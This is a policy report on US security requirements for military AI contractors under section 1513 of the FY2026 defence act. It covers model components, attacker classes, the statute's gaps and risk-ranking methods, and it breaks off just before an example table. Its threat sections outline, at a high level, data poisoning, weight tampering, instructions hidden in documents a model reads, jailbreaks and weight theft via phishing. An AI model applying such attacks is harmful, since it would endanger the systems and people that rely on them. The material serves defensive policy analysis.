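# Security requirements for highly capable military AI systems and their contractors

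## What a military AI system consists of and who attacks it

Security requirements for military AI are the rules a defence ministry sets for protecting the AI systems it buys against theft and interference, including rules for the companies that build and run them. In the United States, the central text is U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual act that authorises defence spending. It requires the Department of Defense (DoD) to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and impose it by contract on the companies that develop, deploy, store or host that AI. The Trump administration calls the DoD the Department of War, a secondary name based on a September 2025 executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In late 2026, the administration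 also began to write "Super Intelligence" where the statutes use "artificial intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) explains that the new label doesn't change the technologies or the security rules.

Much of this AI consists of commercial language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and analyse documents. The DoD mostly licenses these models. Cameron Stanley, its AI chief, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that its policy is to pay for a licence, adapt the commercial model with military data, and build custom systems only where necessary. The security of military AI therefore depends heavily on companies that sell much the same products to the public.

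### How far the DoD relies on commercial models

Most DoD staff access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the portal is intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors.

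Official counts of actual users are hard to reconcile. On 1 May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reported over 1.3 million users in five months, and a later department notice reported over 1.6 million in six. Both totals are cumulative, so they include anyone who tried the portal even once. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, claimed that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). That is hard to believe if only about 1.6 million had ever opened the portal, and he was more likely citing the cumulative figure. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a senior official's weekly count that September. If that count is correct, more than half of the eligible staff used the portal that week.

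These counts don't measure how much work the models do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home replaced four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) or connect the model to an inbox.

Classified use involves fewer people, as far as outsiders can tell, but is more consequential. Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence, operations and logistics data. According to Defense One, it facilitated strikes on thousands of targets early in the war with Iran. The DoD laid the groundwork for language models on classified networks in July 2025, when it signed contracts worth up to $200 million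 each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit, and shows that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". By May 2026 the DoD had agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

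Anthropic is missing from that list because it wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The DoD refused the terms and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department has since stopped using all Anthropic products, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

### The parts of a system and who holds them

The developer of a language model, such as OpenAI or Google, first collects training data: text, computer code and images in bulk, and then examples of good answers that people have written or rated. Engineers write the training code and choose the methods, meaning the network design, the data mix and the many settings that keep a long training run stable. During training, thousands of chips pass the data through the network in batches and adjust the numbers inside it, called the model weights, after each batch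 to improve its predictions. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable chips can run the model without the data, code or money that went into it. Even a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Before release, the developer runs evaluation software on the model. The software consists of test questions, simulated tasks and scoring programs that measure what the model can do and how often it does something it should not.

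A military customer may then want changes to the model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the DoD asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", and Stanley's policy of adapting models with military data also suggests demand for changes. If the changes involve further training, they produce a second set of weights. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so the tuned weights can be more sensitive than the commercial ones.

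Next the weights go to a cloud host, the company that owns the data centre and whose administrators control the machines. Some firms are both developer and host, such as Google, which trains Gemini and runs a cloud. The developer may also keep a role after delivery. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a classified deployment that runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety software around the model and OpenAI staff with security clearances still involved. The agreement rules out deployment "at the edge", meaning on equipment in the field. An edge deployment would put a copy of the weights on a ship or vehicle that an enemy might capture.

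It is less clear whether the DoD itself holds copies of commercial weights. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the DoD's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he wished the department had been more open about whether the four companies with 2025 contracts had given it their weights.

An integrator, Palantir in Maven's case, connects the model to military data and tools. The integrator's assets are easy to overlook: links to databases, standing instructions to the model, permissions that determine what it may read or do, and small applications on top. These assets multiply quickly. Staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran operation, and about half remain in use. Both figures come from one official in one interview, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran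 war, official says* (2026). Lawfare notes that a developer that deals directly with the DoD has different leverage from one whose model is inside another contractor's platform. The second developer may also see less of what happens to its model.

The last component is the operator, the military unit or contractor team that runs the system day to day. Using the model creates prompts, outputs and logs. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian summary of BBC reporting, says that analysts took satellite images and drone footage from Maven and fed them to language models to identify targets and draft summaries for their superiors. A prompt like that is itself intelligence, and a log of many prompts shows what commanders were looking for. Where these records are stored depends on the deployment. Mondaq advises companies to establish, before they negotiate,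 where training, tuning and inference (running the finished model) take place and where prompts, outputs and logs are kept.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

Theft gives a rival the capability, tampering makes the owner's system fail or mislead, and disruption takes the system out of service. The table describes what theft and tampering mean for each asset.

| Asset | Usual holder | What a thief gains | What a tamperer achieves |
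|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer; the DoD for its own tuning data | Material for a rival model, or military information | The model learns a planted fault |
| Code and methods | Developer | The know-how to train the next model | Faults in every later version |
| Weights | Developer and cloud host | A working copy of the model | Changed behaviour in service |
| Evaluation software | Developer and DoD testers | Knowledge of what the tests miss | A faulty model passes |
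| Data links, permissions, applications | Integrator | A map of military data and routines | The model reads false data or exceeds its authority |
| Prompts, outputs, logs | Operator, host, sometimes developer | Plans and intelligence | False answers, or missing evidence of an attack |

A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and no one can recall the copy. Besides using the model, the thief can try millions of inputs on the private copy to find ones that make it fail, then use them against the military system that runs the same model. If a defence department rents a model whose base weights also serve commercial customers from ordinary data centres, securing the classified copy protects the military's tuning and data, but a thief can still take the base model from those data centres.

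Tampering is harder to carry out well, because it has to survive testing and stay hidden until it matters. It is also hard to find, because nobody can read through a trillion weights and spot the ones that make a model overlook a vehicle with a certain marking. An attacker can poison the training data, alter the weights in storage or supply counterfeit hardware. An attacker without access to any of these can still hide instructions in a document that the model will later read. Congress addressed several of these methods in section 1512 of the same act, which requires a DoD-wide AI security policy that covers data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks", which are inputs that bypass a model's restrictions.

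An attacker can cut off access to a model that runs only in a remote cloud by simple means, such as flooding a network, cutting a cable or wiping a server. The break with Anthropic was not an attack, and an enemy would give no notice, but it gives some indication of the damage. Michael admitted that the DoD had relied on a single model, and about six months after the designation roughly 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

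Measures that protect against disruption can increase the risk of theft. Michael's answer to dependence is to keep several models from several companies, which makes sense against disruption. But each added supplier has weights, staff and perhaps military data to protect, which gives thieves more targets.

### The classes of attacker

The least capable attackers are individuals and loose groups who try known tools on any exposed system they find. Competent routine security stops most of them. Criminal groups have staff, money and some patience, and they want something they can sell or hold to ransom. They can readily sell stolen credentials and customer records. It is less obvious who would buy model weights, although a government could pay a criminal group to steal them.

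Many governments can sustain a campaign against a chosen company for months. A few leading intelligence services can also stockpile software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, intercept hardware on its way to a data centre, recruit an employee, and use all of these methods against one target for years. RAND, a US research institute, divides attackers into five classes on a roughly similar basis. Tampering with a military model appeals mostly to states, because the benefit comes on the battlefield and has little resale value.

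Section 6601 of the act directs the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation-state adversaries, the Congressional Research Service reports. Another provision restricts the DoD's use of AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That list is meant for procurement and is a poor guide to which of the four could break into a well-defended laboratory.

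Insiders can belong to any of these classes or to none. A researcher at the developer, an administrator at the host, an integrator's engineer and a soldier at a terminal all have legitimate access to some part of the system. Some insiders sell their access, some yield to pressure from a foreign intelligence service, and many are careless. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, a security executive recalls staff at a hospitality company who uploaded sensitive personnel records through WhatsApp after the application gained an AI assistant. Measures against other dangers can create more insiders. OpenAI's cleared employees help keep its model within agreed limits, but a foreign intelligence service could approach any of them.

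### Categories of government information

US rules grade information by how much protection it needs. Unclassified information includes everything from press releases to routine office files. Some of it, such as technical drawings of military equipment and certain personnel records, is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires its holders to protect. Classified information is information whose disclosure would damage national security. DW lists its three levels as confidential, secret and top secret, and people need a clearance to see it.

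The DoD grades cloud systems to match, using Impact Levels. The GenAI.mil models have cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. Level 6 is for information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for more tightly restricted data. The eight companies' agreements of May 2026 cover both classified levels.

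Mondaq warns that even when a model runs entirely in a DoD environment, its supplier may receive CUI in proposals, during installation or through technical support. The supplier's own network may then fall under the contractor rules checked under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

AI makes these categories hard to apply in other ways too. Garrett Lee, an executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical case in MeriTalk: a model receives maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness reports and deployment information, each properly protected, and someone asks which units will struggle in the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that appears in none of the sources, and it may warrant a higher classification than any of them. Classification and CUI rules apply to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone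 produces or holds on its behalf, so they usually don't cover model weights that a company trained at its own expense for the general market, even if a foreign intelligence service wants them.

A national security system is a computer system that a US agency, or a contractor on its behalf, uses for intelligence, code-making and code-breaking, command of forces, weapons, or other work critical to military and intelligence missions. The term also covers systems that handle classified information, but not payroll and similar office systems. National security systems are subject to stricter security rules than other federal computers, and Congress made them the benchmark for the strongest protection under section 1513. A classified network that runs a language model qualifies, but the commercial cluster on which the developer trained that model normally does not, even when it holds the same weights.

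## What section 1513 of the US defence law requires

Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to create a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for what Congress calls covered AI technology. This term means AI that the DoD acquires, including components such as code and weights. The section doesn't bind companies directly, so a company can't breach it until the DoD changes its contracts.

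### What the framework must cover

U.S. Congress listed seven aspects of security for the framework to address:

1. Risks to and from the DoD's workforce, including insider threats.
2. Training, from general awareness of AI security to the education of specialists.
3. Supply-chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data.
4. Tampering by adversaries.
5. Theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data.
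6. Day-to-day security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting.
7. An evaluation of commercial products that monitor and assess AI systems continuously.

The item on insiders mentions only the DoD's own workforce, although a researcher at the developer or an administrator at the cloud host often has access to more of the model than a soldier does. None of the seven items mentions disruption. The DoD can still cover contractor insiders and disruption, because the framework must address "all relevant aspects" of security and the seven items are only examples, but an official who works only from the list could miss them.

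Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. The level of protection depends on that risk rather than on price or the number of users, so a targeting model with 50 users could warrant far more protection than a chatbot with a million. The risk includes harm outside the DoD. If a rival stole a commercial model from a contractor and used it to speed up weapons research, the theft would be a national security risk even though the DoD's own systems would still work.

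To the maximum extent feasible, the DoD must draw on existing cybersecurity documents, including the Special Publication 800 series from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It must also build the framework as an extension of programmes it already runs, including CMMC. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, interprets this as an endorsement of CMMC as the natural base for AI security rules. Reuse could spare contractors a second set of assessors and paperwork. However, CMMC mainly checks the protection of CUI, which usually doesn't include the weights of a commercial model. To cover the weights, the DoD would have to change what CMMC protects as well as add controls.

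Section 866 of the same act discourages new cybersecurity rules. It required the DoD to standardise its cybersecurity requirements by 1 June 2026 and to reduce the number of contract-specific ones, according to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*. It also requires central approval of new cybersecurity rules. An AI clause will therefore need approval from officials who have been told to remove duplicate requirements.

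### How subsection (a)(5) treats the most capable systems

Subsection (a)(5), headed "Addressing extreme security risks", covers the strongest protection and is the most loosely drafted part of section 1513.

Subparagraph (A) is headed "Highly capable cyber threat actors", but its text is about highly capable AI. The DoD must give priority to the "most highly capable" systems that attackers are likely to want most, and it must use risk assessments and threat reports to identify them. Subparagraph (B) then requires contractors to defend against the threat actors "described in subparagraph (A)", but the only description there is that they might be interested in AI. On the text alone, these actors could be a criminal gang or a leading intelligence service, which call for very different defences.

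American courts use headings to interpret unclear text, and this heading points to the strongest attackers. The benchmark in (B) does too, because the government protects national security systems with foreign intelligence services in mind. A framework that stopped only criminals would therefore be hard to justify under (a)(5).

Congress didn't define "most highly capable". It gave no threshold of computing power, test score or list of dangerous tasks. The phrase is also relative, so the systems it describes change whenever a developer releases a better model. A model that needed the strictest protection in January could be surpassed by December, and the DoD would then have to decide whether to relax its security, even though a thief could do just as much with it as before.

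Congress was vague about capability elsewhere in the act too. Section 1535 sets up a committee to plan for artificial general intelligence but doesn't define the term, although an earlier version of the bill did, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that section 1533, on the assessment of AI models, counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 DoD users a year, and that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer. They accept that there is a case for some vagueness, since standards written into a statute can soon be out of date and are difficult to change.

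Subsection (a)(5) is also unclear about what kind of capability counts. A small model that only detects submarines in sonar recordings would fail most general tests, but a rival navy might want it more than any chatbot. The proportionality rule favours strict protection for such a model, because its theft would do great harm. Subsection (a)(5) gives it priority only if "capable" can mean capable at a particular military task. The DoD is free to adopt that meaning and probably should, because otherwise the framework would rank the same model high under one provision and low under another.

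Subparagraph (B) also requires the top tier to provide protection "similar" to that of national security systems. The statute cites the legal definition of those systems, which identifies them by what they do and lists no security measures. An unclassified command system and a top-secret intelligence network both qualify, and the DoD protects them very differently, so "similar" allows a wide range of protections.

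Congress also did not explicitly assign the most capable AI to the top tier. Lawyers assume that it did. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) describes a framework that focuses on highly capable systems and applies protections in line with those of national security systems. That is the natural reading, but the DoD still has to decide the number of tiers and the test for placing a system in each.

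Subparagraph (C) directs the DoD to design any additional requirements to cover all of its software, as far as feasible, with AI-specific components where necessary. One practical argument for this is that a spy who wants model weights will often exploit stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which work against any other target too. The disadvantage is that a rule strict enough for a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced available, would be excessive for payroll software, and a compromise would probably be too weak for the model. The permission to add AI-specific components is therefore likely to be important.

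### From framework to contract

Subsection (b) directs the secretary to amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which sets the clauses in DoD contracts, "or take other similar action". Contractors would then have to follow the framework's "best practices", although best practices are usually advisory.

The alternative to a DFARS amendment is useful because the DFARS doesn't govern every deal. The DoD often pays for prototypes through "other transactions", which are agreements largely exempt from ordinary procurement rules. Section 1513 applies to companies with a contract "or other agreement", so the DoD would need to write the same duties into those agreements separately.

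The requirements must be tailored narrowly to the technology each company handles, as far as practicable, and calibrated to the task it performs. For example, a cloud host that stores weights would need tight control over its administrators' accounts, but it may never handle the training data and so would have no reason to screen it for poisoned data. This instruction is hard to reconcile with subparagraph (C), which favours general rules for all software. A common baseline with separate additions for developers, hosts and integrators would satisfy both, and Congress qualified both instructions with phrases such as "to the extent feasible". The secretary must also weigh the requirements against the drawbacks of slower AI development.

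Under subsection (c), the DoD must seek to involve industry and academia through a new or existing public-private partnership. Subsection (d) requires an implementation plan with timelines, milestones, resources, funding and measures of progress. The plan is part of the framework, which has no deadline, so the DoD decides both what timetable to set and when to finish the plan.

Section 1513 sets only one deadline, which required the DoD to send the congressional defence committees an update on implementation within 180 days of enactment, by 16 June 2026. An update can be just a letter reporting that work has begun. Section 1512, which orders the DoD's internal AI security policy, is stricter. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists a 180-day deadline for the policy itself.

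### Who and what the definitions include

A covered entity is a company or other body that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI technology under an agreement with the DoD. The table shows how this definition applies to some typical cases.

| Organisation | Covered entity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that licenses a model directly to the DoD | Yes | It develops the model under a DoD agreement |
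| Cloud company that runs the model for the DoD | Yes | It stores and hosts the model |
| Integrator that puts another firm's model into a DoD platform | Yes | It deploys the model |
| Developer that supplies only the integrator | Not on the literal text | It has no agreement with the DoD |
| Contractor that uses AI only for its own work | No | The DoD has not acquired that AI |
| AI laboratory with no DoD business | No | It has no DoD agreement |

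The most serious of these gaps concerns developers that supply their models through an integrator, because they may hold the original weights. The DoD could close it by requiring integrators to pass the same duties down to their suppliers. Freshfields expects the DoD to do this and the AI rules to extend deep into the supply chain, as CMMC does.

The exclusion of internal use makes sense when a shipbuilder's staff draft emails with a chatbot, but it is harder to justify when a contractor uses an AI coding assistant to write missile software. The DoD acquires the software but not the assistant, so section 1513 doesn't cover the assistant, even if an attacker has tampered with it so that it inserts flaws into the code. Other rules still apply to the contractor, including those on CUI if staff give the assistant any.

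Section 1513 does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing to the DoD, however capable its models are. It has presumably not covered Anthropic's models since the DoD stopped using the company's products. Losing the DoD as a customer does not make a model less interesting to foreign intelligence services.

The definition of covered AI technology depends on the word "acquired". A paid licence almost certainly counts as acquisition, since otherwise section 1513 would miss most of the AI that the DoD uses. It is less clear whether the DoD "acquires" a model when its staff download the weights for free from the internet. Those weights are already public, so there is no secret to steal, but someone could still tamper with the DoD's copy.

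Once the DoD has acquired a system, the definition includes all associated components in the system's development and deployment: source code, weights, details of methods and algorithms, development data and evaluation software. On a literal reading, section 1513 covers these assets even at a commercial laboratory, because the weights in the developer's own data centre are identical to those in the military copy. The rules on CUI and national security systems usually don't apply there. Congress also specified that the DoD's duties relate to storage, which suggests that they aren't limited to running systems.

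The DoD could also read the section more narrowly. It could cite the instruction to tailor its rules narrowly, apply them only to the copy it uses, and avoid a dispute with suppliers over how they run their laboratories. That would cost less but leave the base model exposed. If the DoD takes the broad view, the effects will extend well beyond defence, because a developer can hardly secure the same weights to two different standards. Crowell & Moring expects DoD purchasing to influence security standards across the general AI market.

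The list of components doesn't include prompts, outputs or logs, although these may contain military plans. The DoD could still cover them, because the list isn't exhaustive and the framework must separately address the theft of "data".

### How Congress wrote section 1513

Section 1513 came from the Senate. On 9 July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 26-1 for a defence bill that contained a cybersecurity and physical security framework for AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. When the full Senate passed the bill in October, the committee's provision was section 1627, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Its subject, physical and cybersecurity procurement requirements for AI systems, matches the title of the enacted section 1513.

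The House bill had a related proposal, section 1531, which the House Armed Services Committee titled "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Security in the Department of Defense". Section 1512 now has that title, so the House text probably became the basis for the DoD's internal policy, and the Senate text the basis for contractors' duties.

The Senate bill also contained section 1621, which GovWin summarises as a public-private cybersecurity partnership to protect highly capable AI systems. The Congressional Research Service summary of the act's cyber provisions lists no separate section for it. Section 1513 may retain parts of the idea, since subsection (a)(5) refers to highly capable AI and subsection (c) calls for consultation through a public-private partnership. However, the Senate committee could have written both passages independently of section 1621.

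If subsection (c) is a reduced version of the partnership, the change was substantial. A standing partnership could have helped companies protect their models directly, perhaps with government intelligence about attackers. Subsection (c) only lets companies give input while the DoD writes the framework.

The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* reports that leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a text without a formal conference committee. They released it on 8 December as an amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill. The House approved it two days later by 312-112, the Senate followed on 17 December by 77-20, and President Trump signed it the next day. Members thus had little time to examine section 1513 of the 1,259-page act, which may help to explain why the section's heading doesn't match its text.

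### Implementation by late 2026

The 16 June deadline for the update has passed, and outsiders can't tell whether the DoD met it. No copy seems to have become public, but the update goes to the congressional committees and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The DoD also doesn't seem to have published a draft framework or a proposed DFARS rule to implement section 1513, although it could be working on both internally.

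*Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner commentary published after the deadline, argues that the contents of the framework matter more than the report to Congress. That is right in the long run, but June was the only date in section 1513, and any further pressure has to come from Congress. Basumallik and colleagues recommend letters, hearings and requests for briefings.

The history of CMMC suggests a long wait for an AI rule. Congress ordered a cybersecurity framework for defence contractors in the act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019. The DoD published the final contract rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (Federal Register, 2025), on 10 September 2025, almost six years later. At that pace, the AI rule would arrive in 2031. This may be too pessimistic, because the DoD can reuse the assessment system it had to create for CMMC. Even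 in half the time, the rule would arrive in late 2028, several generations of models from now.

Observers disagree about how committed the DoD is to AI security. Basumallik and colleagues note that Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 put speed above almost everything else, and they expect the DoD to favour speed over security. Kraus also sees a willingness to take risks but considers cybersecurity an exception, because Hegseth included secure use in his definition of responsible AI. Both views could be right, since Hegseth may want secure AI and still resist any particular rule that delays a new model by three months.

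Congress could amend section 1513 through the defence act for fiscal year 2027, but there is little sign that it intends to. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed changes to other parts of the 2026 act, such as its programme to monitor weapons for cyberattacks. The subcommittee's summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—NATIONAL DEFENSE AUTHORIZATION ACT FOR FISCAL YEAR 2027* lists no change to section 1513. The draft has its own section 1513, but that section covers autonomous weapons, not contractor security. The draft also proposes AI incident reporting.

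A more closely related proposal, Representative Bynum's *AMENDMENT TO RULES COMM. PRINT 119–33*, would revise the DFARS to require a "functional bill of materials" for AI, broadly an inventory of what a system contains. This inventory would help the DoD identify developers whose models reach it through an integrator.

Congress had still not finished the 2027 act in late 2026. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows Mike Rogers, who chairs the House committee, discussing what the negotiated version might contain. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act together with the defence spending bill. Negotiators could therefore still add a deadline for the framework. In the meantime, companies that sell AI to the DoD follow the ordinary procurement rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls and supply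 chains, which National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) describes as existing law applied to a new technology.

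## Ranking systems by risk assessment

The U.S. Congress told the DoD to base its priorities on risk assessments and threat reporting, but did not specify a method. Some kind of ranking is unavoidable because, as Ron Ross of NIST said of information technology in general, "we cannot protect everything we own or manage to the highest degree".

To rank AI systems by risk, the DoD can draw on two official methods, both of which predate the military's use of language models. NIST has a general guide to risk assessment. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for national security systems across the US government, has a procedure for sorting these systems by the harm a security failure would cause.

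### The steps of an assessment

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) divides risk assessment into four steps: prepare, conduct the assessment, communicate the results, and maintain the assessment as circumstances change. During preparation, officials settle the purpose, scope and assumptions. They also choose a risk model, which lists the factors to estimate and how they relate, and decide whether to begin with attackers, assets or weaknesses. For AI it makes sense to begin with assets, because a developer, a cloud host and the DoD may all hold the same weights, and analysts who begin with one organisation's network could miss the other copies.

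In the second step, analysts trace how a threat source, such as a foreign intelligence service, could start an attack that exploits a vulnerability and causes harm. NIST prefers whole scenarios to a list that pairs each threat with one vulnerability, because some vulnerabilities matter only after an attacker has exploited others. In a scenario for model theft, an attacker might send a deceptive email to an engineer at the developer, steal the engineer's password, and slowly copy the model's weights to a server abroad.

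Analysts then estimate the chance that someone will start such an attack within a stated period and the chance that it will do harm once started. They combine the two into an overall likelihood. Impact is the size of the harm, and NIST includes harm to other organisations and to the nation. This suits section 1513, which also counts harm outside the DoD.

NIST defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact but doesn't prescribe a formula. Analysts can give a single total or separate scores for different kinds of harm. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement", since they depend on the data and the assessors' skill. Recording the reasons for each value makes it easier for a second team to repeat the assessment.

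A risk assessment is valid only for a limited time, and NIST wants agencies to assess a system before they acquire it and throughout its life. Assessing early is particularly useful for commercial AI, because the DoD has more influence over a supplier's security before signing the contract.

Assessors should take care when adding up risk across several systems. The worst-case impact normally sets an upper limit on a single system's risk, but NIST notes that this limit may not hold when several risks materialise together. That is more likely when systems share a model. If ten military systems run the same base weights, an attacker who steals the weights once can use the copy to practise attacks against all ten. The DoD should therefore record which systems share weights and assess the shared model as a separate asset.

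### Sorting by confidentiality, integrity and availability

CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), known as CNSSI 1253, starts from three properties of information. Information has confidentiality if only authorised people can read it, integrity if nobody has improperly altered it, and availability if users can reach it when they need it. Attacks on these properties correspond roughly to theft, tampering and disruption, respectively.

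Officials list every type of information in a system and rate the harm from losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. The federal standard behind these ratings defines low as limited harm, moderate as serious harm, and high as severe or catastrophic harm. For each of the three properties, the system takes the highest rating among its information types. A system with moderately sensitive data that must never go offline might therefore be rated M-M-H, for moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity and high availability.

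For ordinary federal systems, officials use only the highest of the three ratings, so they would treat this system as high overall. CNSS keeps the ratings separate, so the owner can protect the system strongly against outages without having to apply the strictest secrecy rules.

The table applies the procedure to three invented AI systems. The ratings are illustrative.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Reasoning |
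|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | High | Moderate | Moderate | A thief gains a leading model, but staff check its answers and other models can replace it |
| Targeting model | High | High | High | An enemy could learn to evade it, corrupt it or disable it during a battle |
| Logistics model | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Its data has some intelligence value, but planners can return to older software |

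The ratings determine a baseline of security controls, which officials then adapt to the system. The CNSS baselines assume that insider threats exist and that advanced attackers may already be inside the network. Officials may remove a control if it addresses no risk to the system, but not because they lack the money for it. They can also add an overlay, a ready-made set of controls for a particular technology or threat. The AI-specific components that section 1513 permits would fit naturally in an AI overlay.

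This procedure is a sound way to decide what kind of protection a system needs, but a weak way to rank systems. Officials rate only the consequences of a failure and don't consider current information about attackers until they adapt the controls. The scale is also coarse. The general model and the targeting model both have a high rating for confidentiality, and the procedure doesn't indicate which to secure first.

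CNSS leaves the rating of each information type to its owner. If the developer counted as the owner of commercial model weights, it would rate the sensitivity of its own product and might then have to pay for the controls its rating required. The DoD could avoid this conflict of interest by defining model weights as an information type and appointing an official to rate them.

CNSS wrote its instruction for two steps of the Risk Management Framework. The DoD has since replaced that framework with a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that relies more on automation and continuous monitoring, according to Akin Gump's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025). The CNSS instruction covers national security systems throughout the government, so the ratings will probably remain in use.

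### Measures of "highly capable"

The simplest measure of capability is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data and then by six. For a model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion word fragments, the result is about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

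Compute is easy to verify if the developer shares its records, and officials can estimate it before training starts. But it measures what went into the model rather than what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. It also doesn't account for military data. A few days of extra training on classified images might add only a tiny fraction to total compute but make the weights far more sensitive.

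General benchmarks directly measure performance on standard sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, which allows comparisons between suppliers. They become less useful when the leading models all score close to the maximum, or when the questions leak into training data. Scores also depend on the software around the model, including the tools and time it gives the model. Someone who stole the weights could build better software and get better performance than the official score suggests.

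Dangerous-capability tests are closer to the purpose of section 1513. Testers examine, for example, whether a model can find and exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. They need to test the model without the developer's usual restrictions, since someone who steals the weights can often remove those restrictions with further training.

Several developers use such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for those that could create new ones. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter security because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

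The DoD could use these decisions as early warnings, but it shouldn't let them determine its ranking, because the developer writes the threshold, runs many of the tests and pays for the extra security. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offers a more independent check. It tests models on cyber tasks graded by the experience a human would need, from apprentice to expert, and on attacks against simulated networks that require a long series of steps.

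None of these measures would pick out a specialised military model such as a submarine detector, which can't answer a benchmark question or write an exploit. A detector with 100 million weights and 10 billion pieces of training data would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to train by the same estimate, some 15 million times fewer than the large model above.

Officials would identify such a model by its importance to a mission. They would ask what commanders could no longer do if the model failed, how long a replacement would take, and what an enemy could do with a copy. The answers are subjective, and a programme office has an incentive to describe its own system as vital. This measure also underrates a frontier model that the DoD uses only for office work, because theft of that model could do great harm without disrupting any mission.

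| Measure | Large general model | Targeting model | Logistics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Very high | Low | Low |
| General benchmarks | Very high | Hardly applicable | Low |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Potentially high | Low | Low |
| Importance to a mission | Depends on use | Very high | Moderate |

Requiring a full assessment for any system that scores very high on either measure would be better than averaging the two. If the targeting model scored 1 out of 10 for dangerous capability and 9 for importance, its average would be 5, and a mediocre office assistant with two scores of 6 would outrank it. Compute and benchmarks could be an inexpensive way to flag general models for testing, but a low result shouldn't exempt any system.

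### An example with three systems

The full assessment could use a simple formula that follows NIST's factors:

annual risk = chance of a serious attempt × chance that it succeeds × loss

Loss is on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst loss the DoD considers plausible. All the numbers in the table are invented.

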